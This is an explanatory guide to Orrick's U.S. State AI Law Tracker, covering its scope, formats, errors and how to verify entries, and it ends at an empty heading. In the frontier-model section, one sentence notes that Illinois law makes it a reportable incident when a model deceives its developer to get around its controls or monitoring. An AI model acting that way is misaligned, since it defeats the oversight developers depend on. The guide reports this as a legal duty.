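# Orrick's U.S. State AI Law Tracker

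## What the tracker is, who publishes it and how it began

Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* is a free online table of the artificial intelligence laws that US states have enacted. Its publisher, Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, is a San Francisco law firm with a large technology practice. Each row covers one law, or part of one, and lists the state, subject, effective date, main duties and penalties. In the copy of 26 October 2026, every state except Alaska and Ohio has at least one row. The table has no official standing, so if a row differs from the statute, the statute governs.

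### From bill to binding duty

A state AI law begins as a bill introduced by a legislator. A committee examines the bill and often rewrites it, then the full chamber votes. If it passes, the second chamber repeats these steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. A bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2026), a chart from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), has a column for each stage, from "introduced" to "signed".

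Most state AI bills do not become law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a company that follows state legislation, counted 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 136 enacted by late November, or about one in eight. In 2024, 635 were introduced and 99 were enacted.

A bill that passes becomes an enacted law, but it may not bind anyone yet. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick. It will require the largest developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed it as bill A 6453A and then amended it through a second bill, S 8828. The state has since codified it, or added it to the permanent collection of New York statutes, as Article 44-B of the General Business Law. Lawyers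 cite it by that article, while news stories from 2025 use the bill number.

The effective date listed in the tracker can be the first of several. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for companies that provide generative AI systems, but large online platforms have until 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones until 1 January 2028. Effective dates can also change. In September 2025, Orrick reported delays to the Colorado AI Act, a law on automated decisions about people, in the headline of its monthly newsletter. Colorado then amended the act in 2026, and the tracker now lists its effective date as 1 January 2027.

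Some statutes leave the details to an agency. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal to notify employees. The rules on when and how they must do so were still only proposed in the October 2026 copy of the tracker.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Under California's law on frontier models, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Under its law on companion chatbots, people injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation. A court can also enjoin a law, which blocks its enforcement. Orrick marks two California laws on election deepfakes as enjoined because of the federal case *Kohls v. Bonta*, AB 2839 "narrowly" and AB 2655 "broadly". Both laws' effective dates passed long ago, so someone who checked only the dates would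 think them fully in force.

For each law, a company needs to know whether it has been enacted, when each duty starts, whether any rules still have to be written and whether a court has intervened. A company that sells the same product nationwide has to check this in every state, and the laws differ in small ways that matter to engineers. For instance, from 1 January 2027 the operator of a companion chatbot must remind minors in Washington at least once an hour that they are talking to a machine. In Idaho the duty starts on 1 July 2027, and the operator can meet it with either a permanent notice or a reminder every three hours.

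Congress could simplify this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but it has mostly left the field to the states. One narrow exception is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act on nonconsensual intimate images. In July 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Trackers meet a demand created by the resulting confusion among companies. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026) described states as legislating "on an ad hoc basis" in the absence of a federal AI law, and companies as "understandably confused".

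### Orrick and its AI Law Center

Orrick was founded in 1863 and has more than 1,000 lawyers in over 25 offices. AI companies are an important part of its business. In February 2026, Orrick said it was advising more than 115 companies on AI technology or policy. It also defends AI developers in class actions over their training data, and advocates on behalf of companies and investment funds for what it calls "responsible AI legislation".

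The lobbying work deserves a closer look, because it concerns the same kind of laws that the tracker summarizes. In Orrick's *A Guide to AI Legislative Advocacy* (2024), a set of slides from October of that year, the firm counted 67 AI bills introduced in the states in 2022, 190 in 2023 and 725 in 2024. It then offered a three-tier method for deciding which state legislatures to engage with. (MultiState's count for 2024 was 635, which suggests how loose the term "AI bill" is.)

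This probably doesn't make the tracker's wording suspect. The rows paraphrase duties and penalties in a flat style and contain no arguments for or against a law. The firm also has an interest in accuracy, since a client who relied on a wrong row would be unhappy. The firm has more room for judgment in choosing which laws to include, as discussed below.

The tracker is part of Orrick's AI Law Center website and covers only the United States. On 12 August 2026, the site's home page showed the tracker first, followed by a timeline of duties under the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI) and then links to official information about AI laws in other countries. Most of the page described the firm's services.

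### The start date and the change of name

The tracker has no known launch date or launch notice. The earliest trace of it is a copy from 18 September 2024 of what Orrick then called its AI Resource Center, where the firm already offered the tracker and promised monthly updates. On the same page, Orrick cited a 2024 ranking by the magazine *American Lawyer* and its own energy deals of 2023, so it wrote or revised the text in 2024. The tracker may have launched that year, but the firm could also have been updating an older page.

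The evidence shows only that the AI Law Center had launched by September 2024, though some reference works give 2024 as the launch year. Sizzltek Wiki's *Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, is one of them. Its only footnote for the date leads to a *Legal Tech News* story whose headline is about a different Orrick site, the Online Safety Resource Center. The story may also mention the AI site, but the headline is weak support for the date.

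The name changed some time in the following ten months. By 4 July 2025, Orrick was advertising an "AI Law Center & US Law Tracker" on its site for startups and investors, with the line "Check out our 50-state tracker". The first issue in the newsletter's current list is also from July 2025, but no evidence links it to the name change.

The online safety site, a sister project, is a similar table of state laws that protect children and other users online. It later went through the same change and is now Orrick's *Online Safety Law Center*. Its old name, "Online Safety Resource Center", still appears in places, including the link to it on the map version of Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, copied on 27 June 2026. Finding old copies of either table may require searching under both names.

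### Which laws get in

In September 2024 the tracker covered "key AI-specific laws in effect today that may impact your business". A footnote excluded biometric laws, which govern data such as fingerprints and face scans, and comprehensive privacy laws, which give a state's residents general rights over the personal data that companies hold about them.

Sixteen months later, in the PDF edition of Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dated 13 January 2026, Orrick had dropped the word "specific" and described the contents as "key AI laws that may impact your business". That edition already included California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or materially influence decisions about people. The full table of 26 October 2026 no longer has the footnote, and it lists 21 state privacy acts in their own rows, from Alabama's to Virginia's.

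Orrick includes these privacy acts because they give people a right, which varies by act, to opt out of automated processing that evaluates things like their finances, health or behavior to decide on a loan, a home, insurance or a job. The rows cover only that right and closely related duties, and most end with a warning that other obligations may apply, so a company can't use them as a guide to a whole act.

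Six of the 21 acts (those of Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Oregon and Texas) had taken effect before the September 2024 copy, but Orrick deliberately left them out. It added them later because it had broadened its criterion to cover other kinds of law. Part of the table's growth since then therefore doesn't reflect growth in AI legislation.

The change made sense for the tracker's purpose, because an employer that screens applicants with software has to respect an opt-out right whether or not the statute has "AI" in its title. The tracker still seems to exclude biometric laws. It has no row for Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, the best-known law of that kind, although its row for Texas's general AI law includes a note that the law clarifies how the state's biometric statute applies to AI.

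Besides statutes, the tracker now includes some agency regulations, such as the California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions in employment and New Jersey's rules on disparate impact, which is discrimination that results from a practice neutral on its face. It also lists one city law, New York City's Local Law 144, among the New York State rows. That law bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a recent bias audit. The tracker does not include pending bills, even those close to passing.

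Two parts of the criterion have to be read loosely. The October table still appears under the question "Which states have AI laws in effect today?", but "enacted" would be the accurate term, because many rows cover laws that take effect later. The latest of these, a California law on the registration of AI auditors, takes effect on 1 January 2029.

The phrase "may impact your business" is just as loose. The table includes an Idaho law that denies legal personhood to AI, duties that fall only on state agencies, and a 2006 Missouri definition of child pornography that happens to cover computer-generated images. Orrick doesn't define "key", so a law may be missing from the table because the firm judged it minor, considered it off-topic or overlooked it.

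Orrick's *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026) put the tracker's contents at more than 160 state AI laws. *From Proposal to Passage*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, found 27 pieces of enacted state legislation in 14 states for the years 2023 to 2025. The Forum counted only laws from those three years that bear on private developers and deployers of AI. Neither number is wrong, but a total such as 160 means little unless the reader knows which laws were counted.

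### Readers, promotion and outside use

Orrick recommends its AI newsletter to in-house legal teams, data governance professionals, business leaders and anyone else who manages AI risk. The tracker's use of the phrase "your business" suggests that it is meant for the same audience. The newsletter covers news outside the tracker's table of enacted state laws, such as the opposition of 24 state attorneys general to federal efforts that could preempt state AI rules, or a possible delay to an EU deadline.

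The tracker is also marketing, and the firm is open about it. In May 2026 Orrick listed it among its "Client Solutions". On its AI practice page, Orrick answers a sample question about the latest state laws on generative AI by telling readers to consult the AI Law Center, subscribe to the updates, and contact the firm's privacy team about how the laws apply to their business. It is common in legal publishing to offer a free summary of the law and charge for advice on a particular case.

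Few outside citations of the tracker are known. The clearest example is PS Forum's *AI Chatbots and the Future of Online Safety*, a set of conference slides from November 2025 that lists the AI Law Center as a resource alongside material from the Future of Privacy Forum, Georgetown Law and the Federal Trade Commission. In-house lawyers may well consult the table every week without citing it, so citations are a poor measure of how many people read it. But their scarcity does mean that the tracker's reputation rests mainly on Orrick's name, with little published outside scrutiny of its rows.

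## How to find the laws that apply to a company or AI system

Orrick publishes the tracker as a map, a page for each state, a table of all the states and a PDF. The pages, the table and the PDF have the same seven columns, so the choice among them depends mostly on how many states a company has to cover and whether it needs a dated record.

### The four formats

The tracker's front page is a map. On 27 June 2026 it listed all 50 states and the District of Columbia, so it is a quick way to look up a single state. But being listed there doesn't mean a state has entries in the tracker, since the full table of 26 October 2026 has no rows for Alaska, Ohio or the District.

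A state page shows only that state's rows. Orrick's *Texas* page had 13 on the same day in June, few enough to read in full. For a company that operates in one state, reading the whole page is the safest method because it doesn't require guessing how Orrick labeled a law.

The all-states table is more useful for a company with customers or staff in several states. Orrick announced in its January 2026 newsletter that readers could search this table and filter it by state, effective date or scope label.

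The PDF is the best format to save if a company may later have to show what it consulted and when, because every page carries the edition's date and the web addresses of the laws are printed at the foot. It is the least convenient format to search. Orrick's edition of 13 January 2026 has 39 pages and refers readers to the website for the latest information.

### The seven columns

The first column, "State/Terr", gives the state, and the second, "AI Scope", gives the row's subject. Each row has only one scope label, so Orrick often splits a law with several subjects into several rows. In the October table, nine of Connecticut's 13 rows link to a single act, SB 5, and they carry five different labels. The act itself has 39 sections with effective dates from October 2026 to January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. (For the same reason, the number of rows is not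 the number of laws.)

The "Relevant Law" column gives each law's name and sometimes notes amendments or court orders. Some names are official titles and others are descriptions, such as "Amendment of Texas CSAM Laws" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Searching by the bill number or code section, listed in the next column, "Law Link", is therefore safer. The links lead to the text of the law, usually on a government website. For some laws Orrick links to a copy on its own server, and for three Colorado laws it reprints the text from Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

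The "Effective Date" column gives a single date, which the web table writes in American order, so 8/2/2026 is 2 August. To find out whether some duties start later, the reader has to check "Key Requirements", a bulleted paraphrase of the main duties. Orrick also mentions exemptions in this column, but not consistently. The row for Nebraska's chatbot law, for example, includes an exclusion for software marketed mainly to businesses, but many other rows leave out the definitions that decide whether a law covers a particular company.

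The last column, "Enforcements & Penalties", usually gives a maximum fine and sometimes names the enforcer. Many entries say only something like "Existing criminal penalties apply" or "Enforced as an unfair or deceptive trade practice", so the reader has to look up the amount in another statute. A maximum fine also doesn't show how likely enforcement is, and the table has no place for other information about this that a company would want. For example, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement* (Cease, Weaver et al., 2025) reported that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

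### The scope labels

A recount of the October table gives 278 rows in 48 states, with 26 scope labels. Orrick doesn't group the labels, but they fall roughly into five kinds:

| Kind | Scope labels, with the number of rows | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Depictions of people | AI CSAM (34), AI Intimate Images (33), AI in Political Advertising (25), AI Likeness (11), AI Deepfakes (6) | 109 |
| What a product does | User-Facing AI (26), Automated Decision-Making (24), AI Transparency (11), Algorithmic Pricing (8), AI in Social Media & Online Platforms (7), AI Robots (2), AI Calling (1) | 79 |
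| Sectors | AI in Government (23), AI Healthcare (21), AI in Education (9), AI in Employment (8), AI in Insurance (5), AI in Real Estate (3), AI in Critical Infrastructure (1) | 70 |
| General legal rules | AI Liability (6), AI Definition (4), AI Privacy (2), AI Ownership (1), Comprehensive AI (1) | 14 |
| Model developers and auditors | Frontier or General-Purpose AI (4), AI Auditor (2) | 6 |

The "User-Facing AI" label mostly covers chatbots. "AI Likeness" covers rights in a person's voice and appearance, and "AI Transparency" covers duties to disclose things such as training data or the fact that AI made an image.

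Nearly two-fifths of the tracker's rows concern depictions of people. A company whose software does not make or distribute pictures, audio or video can skip most of these. The rows are concentrated in a few states. California has 38, Utah 19, New York 16, Texas 14, Connecticut 13 and Colorado 10, while Massachusetts, Missouri, New Mexico and South Carolina have one each.

The labels are only a rough guide, because Orrick sometimes puts similar laws under different ones. Indiana and Illinois both restrict health insurers' use of software to "downcode" claims (pay them at a cheaper billing code), but Indiana's law is under "AI Healthcare" and Illinois's is under "AI in Insurance". Utah's law on mental health chatbots is under "AI Healthcare", while Nevada's is under "User-Facing AI". Louisiana's disclosure rule for AI in election messages is under "AI in Government", so a campaign that filtered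 for "AI in Political Advertising" would not find it.

### Example: a developer of frontier models

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Filtering the October table for "Frontier or General-Purpose AI" gives four rows. The following table combines those rows and corrects some details using the statutes, as explained below.

| Law | Effective date | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Incident reporting deadline | Maximum penalty |
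|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million, for extra duties | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 October 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million, for an internal reporting process | None | $1,000 per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | 10^26 | $500 million, for extra duties | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
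| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer that exactly meets either threshold has not crossed it. California, Illinois and New York also have a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents. In Illinois and New York, these are incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Connecticut row is accurate but easy to misread. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the official text of SB 5, confirms both thresholds and the $1,000 penalty, but its section on frontier models is limited to protecting employees who report dangers. It bars retaliation and requires developers to tell safety staff about their rights. It also gives large developers until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting process, a deadline missing from Orrick's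 row. Developers don't have to report incidents to the state or publish a safety framework. This is probably why Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of this kind, after California and New York, and leaves Connecticut out.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places several duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but Orrick's Illinois row presents all the duties as falling on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 72 hours, refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, a duty the row omits. A startup with $50 million in revenue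 and a large enough model would wrongly conclude from the row that the act didn't apply to it. The million-dollar penalties do apply only to large developers, which reduces the startup's financial risk.

The dates also need checking, because Orrick gives 1 January 2027 for the whole Illinois act, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later. By 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency or face a fine of $1,000 a day, which the row also omits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the two stages and notes that the audit has no counterpart in California or New York law.

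The tracker also doesn't supply the definitions an engineer needs to decide whether an event is a reportable incident and whether the 72 hours to report it have begun. Under the Illinois act, most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. But a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

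For New York, the State Senate's online code, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), confirms the effective date. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms the 72-hour deadline and contrasts it with California's 15 days. Orrick's New York row is almost identical to its Illinois row and also mentions only large developers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article from an insurance and risk publisher, describes requirements for both large and other frontier developers, so the New York row probably has the same gap. The bill that first passed is now a poor guide because the amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the original Article 44-B entirely.

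Except for the 15 days, the California figures come only from Orrick's row. They are plausible because Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois thresholds closely track California's. The California row separates the duties of all frontier developers from those of large ones, unlike the Illinois and New York rows.

Even with these corrections, the four rows don't cover everything that a frontier developer has to do. Under "AI Transparency", the tracker lists a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and a Connecticut law that regulates the terms of AI subscriptions. Under "AI Intimate Images", it lists a Utah law that, from 1 January 2027, will let people sue image generation services over fake intimate pictures, with a safe harbor for services that take certain precautions. A developer that offers a chatbot also needs to check the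 26 "User-Facing AI" rows.

### Example: an employer that uses AI in hiring

For an employer that recruits across the country and uses software to rank applicants, the obvious label is "AI in Employment", which gives eight rows in five states.

Two of the rows are Illinois laws, the notice requirement in force since January 2026 and a law on video interviews in force since 2020. Under the video interview law, an employer that uses AI to analyze the videos must tell applicants, explain how the system works and get their consent. California's civil rights regulations prohibit discriminatory systems and require employers to keep related records for at least four years. New Jersey's rules explain how hiring tools can have a disparate impact. The New York row is New York City's bias audit law, which also lets candidates request an alternative process or accommodation.

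The other three rows are parts of Connecticut's SB 5. When employers give the state formal notice of layoffs, they must disclose whether AI or other technological change played a part. Employers must also tell applicants about certain uses of decision software, and they can't use the software as a defense against a discrimination complaint. Orrick dates all three rows 1 October 2026, but according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, the employment-related AI duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027.

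An employer that stopped at these eight rows would miss two of the most demanding laws, which are listed under "Automated Decision-Making". Colorado's AI Act, as amended, covers decisions about employment, lending, housing, insurance and other matters. Employers must tell applicants before using a covered system. If the outcome is unfavorable, they must explain the system's role and let the applicant ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation. California's privacy regulations also cover employment decisions. They require a risk assessment, a notice before use and a way to opt out, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Both start on 1 January 2027.

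The same label includes the 21 state privacy acts. In all but Florida's, the opt-out right covers decisions about employment opportunities. Whether a job applicant counts as a "consumer" with that right depends on each act's definitions, which Orrick's rows leave out. An employer has to check those definitions before deciding whether it needs an opt-out process. Texas's general AI law, the only row under "Comprehensive AI", bans AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. In total, the employer has at least 31 rows to consider, nearly four times as many as the first search found.

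### A search procedure

Both examples went wrong when the search relied on one label or on Orrick's summary alone. The following procedure guards against both mistakes:

1. List what the company does with AI, and where. "Trains models", "runs a customer chatbot" and "ranks job applicants" are useful entries, while "uses AI" is too vague. For the places, include every state where the company has customers, applicants or staff. Connecticut's frontier model section, for example, applies to anyone "doing business in the state", so a headquarters elsewhere is no protection.
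2. Search several labels for each activity. Start with the label for the sector and the one for what the product does, then add "Comprehensive AI" and "AI Liability", which can affect any company. After that, remove the filters and search the whole table for ordinary words. "Employment" finds the Colorado and California rows that the employment label misses.
3. Put the results in order of effective date, and separate the laws already in force from those still to come. Then look through "Key Requirements" for later dates, since one row can contain several.
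4. Open the law itself for every row that might apply. Read the definitions first, because they often settle whether the law covers the company at all, and then check the start date of each duty and the penalties.

If a search finds nothing for a state, the company may still have duties there. Orrick describes the California and New Jersey employment rules as clarifications of existing discrimination law. The tracker has no row for an employer in Ohio, but that employer still can't use software to discriminate in ways that would be illegal for a human recruiter.

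## How to check that an entry is current, correct and complete

Orrick says on the tracker's web pages that the information "is updated monthly", but the pages have no revision date, so a reader can't tell whether Orrick last edited a row this month or two years ago. Only the PDF has a date, so a reader can check how often Orrick updates the tracker by comparing copies of the PDF with different dates.

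### How often the tracker changes

The tracker grew from 189 rows in the PDF of 13 January 2026 to 278 in the table of 26 October. Rows labeled "User-Facing AI" rose from 8 to 26, and Orrick added the privacy acts of Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont. Most of the growth reflects new legislation, but Orrick sometimes adds an old law late. The January PDF lacked New Jersey's Bot Act, in force since July 2020, which Orrick had added by October.

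Orrick seems to add new laws within a few weeks. Maryland's governor signed HB 895, a law against personalized grocery prices, on 28 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-May-01-2026* (2026). Orrick listed it in the newsletter dated 30 April, though the firm's site files that edition under May, so it may have come out slightly later. Tennessee's SB 837 took effect on 23 April and was in the tracker by 27 May, 34 days later. California's AB 502 took effect on 19 September and was in the tracker by 26 October, 37 days later. The Tennessee and California figures are upper limits because they run from the effective date to the earliest known copy of the tracker that includes the law, and Orrick may have added it sooner.

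These gaps are consistent with monthly updates but don't prove that the tracker is updated monthly. Even a month's delay can matter, because some laws take effect as soon as the governor signs them.

The newsletter has been less regular. Orrick's list of editions, copied on 2 September 2026, begins with those of 30 July, 15 August, 24 September, 31 October, 30 November and 31 December 2025. The January 2026 edition is dated 31 January 2025, an obvious slip. A combined February and March edition followed on 31 March, and the April edition on 30 April. The list ends there, although Orrick kept adding laws to the tracker. A subscriber who relied on the emails would have received no edition covering Colorado's rewritten AI Act, which was in the tracker by mid-June.

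### Colorado's AI Act and its three dates

Orrick's row on Colorado's AI act is the best example of an entry that was correct when written but wrong a few months later. Governor Jared Polis signed the original act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. Perkins Coie's *States Begin to Regulate AI in Absence of Federal Legislation* compared its risk-based approach to that of the EU AI Act. The Colorado act's duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

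In a 2025 special session, the legislature passed SB 25B-004, which moved the start of the AI duties to 30 June 2026. The legal reference site Ungovr lists the bill's own effective date, 28 August 2025, which a reader could easily mistake for the start of the duties. The January PDF correctly gives 30 June as the start date but cites the amendment as "SB205-004", which seems to combine the two bill numbers.

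The legislature rewrote the act before that date, in its 2026 regular session, through SB26-189, effective 1 January 2027. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the new version as a compromise between consumer advocates and business, with an extensive list of exemptions. Orrick's *Colorado* page had the new law and date by 15 June 2026, but someone using the January PDF that day would have expected the old act to take effect in about two weeks.

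| | PDF of 13 January 2026 | Table of 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope label | Comprehensive AI | Automated Decision-Making |
| Effective date | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems, plus a disclosure duty for any AI that interacts with consumers | Software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, loans and similar matters |
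| Developers | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination; documentation | Information for deployers about uses, training data, limitations and human review |
| Deployers (companies that use the system) | Reasonable care, a risk management program, impact assessments, notices, and a chance to correct data or appeal | Notice before use; after an adverse outcome, an explanation, a chance to correct data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
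| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |

A company that followed the PDF would have rushed to complete a risk management program and impact assessments that are no longer in the October row. It would also have prepared the wrong notices. If it only ran a chatbot, it would now be reading the wrong law, because Colorado regulates conversational AI through a separate act, HB 1263, from 1 January 2027.

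Orrick handled this change well, but other lists were slower to reflect it. *US State AI Law Tracker* (Efros, 2026), a technology vendor's list for the second quarter of 2026, still gave the effective date as 1 February 2026 and described the act as not yet in effect.

### Errors a reader can catch

Readers can spot some mistakes without legal research. For example, the October table lists Tennessee's SB 837, which excludes AI from the definitions of "person" and "human being", under Texas. Orrick's Tennessee page listed the law correctly on 27 May 2026, and its Texas page didn't include it on 27 June, so the row moved in the following four months.

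The effective date suggests that this Tennessee law is wrongly listed under Texas. Texas holds its regular legislative sessions in odd-numbered years, and 11 of the other 13 Texas entries have an effective date of 1 September, so 23 April 2026 looks out of place. This error does little harm because the law imposes no duties on companies, but if a chatbot law were misfiled the same way, anyone who read only the Tennessee page would miss it.

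A mistake about California's companion chatbot law could be more serious. The law's audit duty probably starts in July 2027, but an operator reading the October row would conclude that it was already late. That row gives the effective date as 1 January 2026 and includes an independent child safety audit, with a summary due to the attorney general within 30 days. It also notes an amendment by SB 1119, which has its own row, "Adam's Law", with the same audit and an effective date of 1 July 2027. The January PDF, written before the amendment, doesn't include the audit. Orrick therefore probably added the audit to the older row without adding its date.

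Other slips in the October table:

- According to the row for California's AB 1159, a student privacy law, operators of school websites must use pupils' information to train AI. The law almost certainly forbids this, and the summary seems to have lost a "not".
- Connecticut's 2023 law on AI in state agencies now has the citation SB 5, the 2026 act that amended it, beside an effective date of 1 July 2023. The January PDF had the original number, SB 1103.
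- Kansas's ban on the use of DeepSeek by state agencies appears as SB 2313, but the web address printed in the January PDF leads to HB 2313.

A much bigger problem is that the January PDF gives the wrong citation in 27 rows between Rhode Island and Wyoming, including every Texas row. It cites Texas's general AI law, HB 149, as "SB 198", with a link to a West Virginia bill, and cites a section of Wyoming's criminal code for the Texas privacy act. Many of the citations belong to laws further down the table, so the citation column probably shifted during editing. The summaries are still beside the right law names. The Tennessee and Texas web pages had correct citations by May and June, but saved copies of the PDF still have the wrong ones.

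### One law in two rows

California's AI Transparency Act has two rows in the October table, one under "AI Transparency" and one under "AI in Social Media & Online Platforms". Only the transparency row lists the two 2026 amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713, and the duty of large online platforms to let users inspect provenance data, which is information about where a piece of content came from. Orrick hasn't changed the platform row since January, so a social media company that filtered for the platform label would get the older summary.

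Both rows list 2 August 2026 as the effective date, which is misleading in the platform row because all of its duties start in 2027. In the October table, 40 of the 278 rows had future effective dates, most of them in 2027.

Two duties disappeared from the transparency row between January and October. One required providers to offer users a visible label for AI-made content, and the other barred sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering systems that lack the required disclosures. The 2026 amendments probably removed or changed these duties, but a reader has to open the code to confirm this.

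Neither row gives the size threshold. According to Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026), the act as passed in September 2024 covers providers with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A small startup relying on these rows could spend money on a detection tool that it doesn't have to build.

### California's election laws and the court notes

The October table mentions court orders in only two rows, those for AB 2839 and AB 2655, the election deepfake laws at issue in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case in the federal district court for eastern California. The notes don't include the date of either order, whether it is a preliminary block while the case continues or a final judgment, or which parts of AB 2839 remain enforceable.

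Orrick used the same wording in January and October, so the notes don't show what the court did in between. A campaign or platform has to read the latest rulings on the court's docket. The AB 2655 row gives the case number, 2:24cv2527.

California's AB 502, effective 19 September 2026, amends AB 2839 and has its own row in the tracker. AB 2839 originally banned maliciously distributing certain deceptive election deepfakes within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. AB 502 shortens these periods to 30 and 38 days. For the election of 3 November 2026, the ban would have begun on 6 July under the old text but began on 4 October under the new one.

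The AB 2839 row still lists the old periods and doesn't mention AB 502, so someone who found only that row would use the wrong dates. The AB 502 row mentions AB 2839 but has no court note, so someone who found only that row wouldn't know about the litigation. A court or a lawyer would have to determine whether an order against the old text also blocks the amended one.

### Laws with no row

The only practical way to check for missing laws, which are harder to notice than wrong entries, is to compare the tracker with a second list. *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (June 2026), from the law firm Taft, is a good choice because it covers laws from 2019 to 2026 that affect private businesses, a criterion close to Orrick's. Its first entry is Arkansas's HB 1071, on the reproduction of a person's photograph, voice or likeness. Orrick's tracker has 11 "AI Likeness" rows, but none for Arkansas.

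The tracker also has gaps on election deepfakes. The 25 rows under "AI in Political Advertising", plus the Louisiana law under "AI in Government", cover 23 states, but not Texas or Minnesota. Texas's SB 751, passed in 2019, made it a crime to publish a deepfake video shortly before an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Minnesota's HF 1370 of 2023 covers both intimate and election deepfakes, but Orrick's row summarizes only the part on intimate images.

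Orrick probably overlooked the Texas and Minnesota provisions. It kept AB 2839 and AB 2655 in the table after a court blocked them, so by the same practice it would list a blocked Texas or Minnesota law with a note. The table also includes a California bot law from 2019, so age doesn't explain the gaps either. A campaign in either state should look up the current text and any court rulings, because a law's absence from the table is no evidence that it is void.

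### Federal preemption

Federal preemption could make many accurate rows irrelevant at once. Gunderson Dettmer's *2026 AI Laws Update* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI on 11 December 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute, so the administration also asked Congress to preempt state laws it considers too burdensome. Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* found in May 2026 that many states were passing new AI laws anyway. Congress had not yet enacted broad preemption at that point, and state laws continued to apply unless a court had blocked them.

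The federal government can also challenge a state law in court. *AI State Legislation*, an aggregator page, reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit on 24 April 2026 against what appears to be Colorado's original act, and that the court suspended enforcement. This report is unconfirmed until someone checks the court record. The October row for the rewritten act doesn't mention a lawsuit, and the rewrite may have changed what the court still has to decide.

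A row in the tracker can show that a state enacted a law and, if Orrick adds a note, that a court has blocked it. The tracker has no column for pending lawsuits, executive orders or bills in Congress, which are outside its scope. In April, for instance, Orrick reported in its newsletter that a Senate committee had unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off AI companions. If Congress did preempt some state laws, the affected rows would stay the same until Orrick edited them, and courts might take years to settle which laws had been preempted.

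### Checklist

Before relying on a row:

1. Save a copy of it and write down the date, since the web page has none.
2. Open the link and check that the state, bill number and subject match the row. If they don't, search the state legislature's website for the law's name.
3. Search the whole table for the law's name and bill number. If it has several rows, or a newer law amends it, compare their dates and duties.
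4. Read the current statute, not an old copy or the bill as first passed, and look for size thresholds.
5. Search for lawsuits under the law's name and bill number, and read the latest order even if the row has a court note.
6. Check whether Congress has passed a preemption law that covers the subject.
7. Compare the state's rows with a second list before concluding that no law applies.

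## Which tracker to use for which task

Orrick's tracker is most useful for making a first list of the AI duties a state has already enacted. It omits pending bills and is a poor basis for statistics, so those tasks call for other trackers. Publishers define "AI law" differently, and a company that switches trackers without checking the definitions can easily conclude, wrongly, that a law has appeared or vanished.

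### The main alternatives

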